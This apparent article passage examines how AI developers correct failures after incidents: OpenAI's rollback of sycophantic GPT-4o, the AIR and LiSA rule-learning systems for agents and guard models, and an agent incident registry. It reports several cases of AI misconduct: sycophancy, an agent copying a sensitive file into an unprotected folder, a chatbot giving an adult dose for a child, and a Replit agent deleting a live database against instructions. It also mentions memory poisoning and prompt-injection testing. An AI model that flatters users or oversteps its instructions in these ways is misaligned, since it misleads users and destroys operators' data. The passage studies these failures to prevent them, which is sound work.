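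Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, had good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update based on these results, and later called this the wrong decision. A few testers' concerns had little influence against many favourable ratings, much as one recording has little effect on an average gradient.

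OpenAI then changed how it decides on releases. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and said that problems such as deception or a bad personality could now block a release even when the measurements look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its core training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, but did not go into detail.

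OpenAI's immediate correction was to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, which required no new training. Restoring an old version is quick and almost certain to remove a fault that the update introduced, whatever the cause. It also removes the update's improvements, and it only works if an earlier version without the fault exists. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, so the restored version may have had a milder form of the problem. The company's longer account gives no rate of sycophantic answers for either version, so readers can't tell from it how much withdrawing the update helped.

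### Writing a rule after an incident

Editing the system prompt is a simple way to correct a model's behavior without changing its parameters. A company can also store the lesson from an incident as a written rule that a program or the model reads at run time.

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, built such a system for AI agents that use tools. It works as follows:

1. After the agent uses a tool, AIR selects the incident rules for that tool. The agent checks whether any of the incidents they describe has just happened.
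2. If one has, the agent carries out the repairs listed in the rule and stops the task.
3. The agent then writes a new rule about the kind of plan that led to the incident. From then on, AIR blocks any plan that matches it before the agent can act.

In one example, an agent preparing a report on a computer's configuration copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. AIR has the agent delete the copy, then adds a rule that blocks plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders.

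The researchers ran the same risky tasks three times, keeping the new rules from one round to the next.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | New rules in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and running code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated household | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Using a web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

This mostly tests whether the same failures recur, because the tasks were the same each time. Nine rules were enough for the coding tasks that had caused 54 incidents, which is some sign of transfer, but those tasks come from a collection whose categories each contain very similar tasks. The browser tasks varied more, and the agent needed almost as many rules for them as there had been incidents.

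Unlike Sangfor's process, AIR can learn from a single incident, and the agent takes 36 to 94 seconds on average to write the new rule. However, the agent would overlook an incident that developers had not anticipated in the incident rules from step 1. They wrote those rules from the test collections' own lists of risks.

When GPT-5 wrote the incident rules instead, detection was still fairly good, at 85 to 96 percent, but some rules were too narrow or too vague. A rule against putting a metal fork in a microwave missed other dangerous objects, while a rule that a microwave might cause a fire led to false alarms. For the chatbot that recommended an adult dose to a child, a rule about that one medicine would be too narrow, while a rule against discussing doses would be so broad that parents would stop getting useful answers.

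The test for side effects sensibly paired risky household tasks, such as microwaving a fork, with safe look-alikes, such as microwaving a potato. AIR raised no false alarms in 50 safe tasks, though by the 3/n rule the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. The test counted safe tasks that AIR mistook for incidents but not safe plans that the new rules blocked, which is the harm an over-broad lesson would cause. The checks also made safe household and browser tasks take 40 to 44 percent longer.

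### Waiting for more evidence

A rule based on one incident may be wrong, and some reports of failures are mistaken. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), from Google and Seoul National University, describes a more cautious system. A guard model, whose parameters never change, allows or refuses an agent's actions. At the end of each day, a stronger model turns the reported mistakes into general policies in plain language, such as "people in confidential jobs may still share public information." When a similar case comes up, the system adds the relevant policies to the guard model's prompt.

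The system uses a general policy only when there is enough evidence for it. It counts the reports that support the policy and those that contradict it, and calculates a cautious estimate of the policy's accuracy. Starting from the assumption that every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely, it takes the value that the true accuracy has only a 5 percent chance of falling below. With s supporting reports and no contradictions, this is

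$$\text{confidence} = 0.05^{\,1/(s+1)}$$

The system applies a general policy only when its confidence in the policy is at least 0.55, which takes five supporting reports. One supporting report gives a confidence of 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.61. If one report contradicts the policy, the system needs about seven supporting reports.

The rule is less strict than it sounds, because a report counts as support for a new policy if it comes from the same day and has the same correct decision, whatever its subject. Five unrelated actions that the guard should have refused could therefore be enough for the system to adopt a policy based on just one of them.

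The system can also learn from fewer cases. When similar cases call for opposite decisions, it writes narrower rules about what distinguishes them. Under these rules, for example, colleagues may share information for everyday coordination but not a client's insurance details without a clear need. One case of each kind is enough, and the system uses the rules immediately. The two cases work like Winston's arch and near miss, or the van recording and its partner scene.

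Kim and colleagues tested the system on three sets of cases about privacy and harmful actions, in simulations lasting five or ten days. They measured F1, averaged over the two decisions, on test cases the system had not learned from.

| System | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model without memory | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| General policies only, used without checking the evidence | 93.6 | 85.7 |
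| LiSA without the evidence requirement | 95.9 | 85.4 |
| LiSA | 96.2 | 91.7 |

Caution made almost no difference when every report was correct, but it raised the score by about 6 points when a fifth of the reports were wrong. The narrower rules contributed more when the reports were correct, since removing them lowered the score to 93.1.

These are good results for a method that involves no retraining, but the simulation made learning easier than it would be in practice. The system received a report of every mistake it made on 50 or 60 cases a day. Real users report only some mistakes, and often the same ones. The method also depends on similar failures recurring regularly, so a general policy based on a failure that happened only once would usually lack enough support, and might never get it.

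### Rules or retraining

Adding a written rule is much faster than retraining the model. Rules are also easier to correct, because an engineer can read a bad rule and delete it, whereas an over-broad change to the parameters shows up only in tests. If the company replaces its model, it can keep the rules. But rules take up space in the prompt and add processing time, and they work only if the model applies them correctly.

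The evidence of transfer in real use is stronger for retraining than for rules, at least for guard models. Sangfor tested its model on customers' traffic and on attacks devised by other researchers, while LiSA has been tested only in simulations and AIR's tests mostly repeated the same tasks. A company could block a failure within minutes with a narrow rule, then keep the rule until a retrained model has passed its tests.

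Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that an agent's memory can turn a temporary failure into a lasting one, because the agent may later treat something it stored by mistake, or something an attacker planted, as established knowledge. They recommend recording where each memory came from, giving it an expiry date and making it easy to delete. Sangfor keeps people in charge of confirming failures to make it hard for an attacker to corrupt the process.

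### Why so few near misses reach anyone

All of these methods need someone to notice and report the failure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 publicly reported events involving AI agents from 2022 to 2026. In 336 of them, a system built on generative AI took the action itself, and 81 of those (24 percent) led to actual harm. That share depends heavily on how the events became public, as the figures for the full registry show, so it does not measure the risk of using an agent.

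| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to or by the developer | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

The second row, the most relevant here, includes the case of a coding agent on the software platform Replit that reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025, after repeated instructions not to change anything. Of the 92 failures without an attacker, only five did no harm. If near misses were ten times as common as harmful failures, there would have been about 870 of them. In aviation, harmless errors outnumber accidents by far more than ten to one.

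The missing near misses probably happened, but nobody published them. The registry accepts only events with a public source, and a company whose safeguard stopped an agent from deleting a database has little reason to announce it. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not indicate whether any safeguard worked. Kumar and colleagues write that "controls that hold are seldom reported". Their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in what the registry includes, but this gap is plausible.

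InjecAgent, a widely used test of agents, has 1,054 cases, all of which involve an attacker. A developer who relied on it alone would not test for failures like the one at Replit, which involved no attacker.

Often nobody notices a near miss. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that many failures of AI systems look like ordinary operation and are spread over several components, so people get used to them. If an agent asks to delete the wrong folder and the user clicks "no", the user has prevented an accident, but the log shows only a declined request. Kasneci and Kasneci want companies to set up easy and protected ways to report such events, as aviation did in the 1970s. They also suggest measuring how many seriously wrong outputs get corrected before they have any effect. To do that, a company would have to go through its declined requests and undone actions and work out which were near misses.
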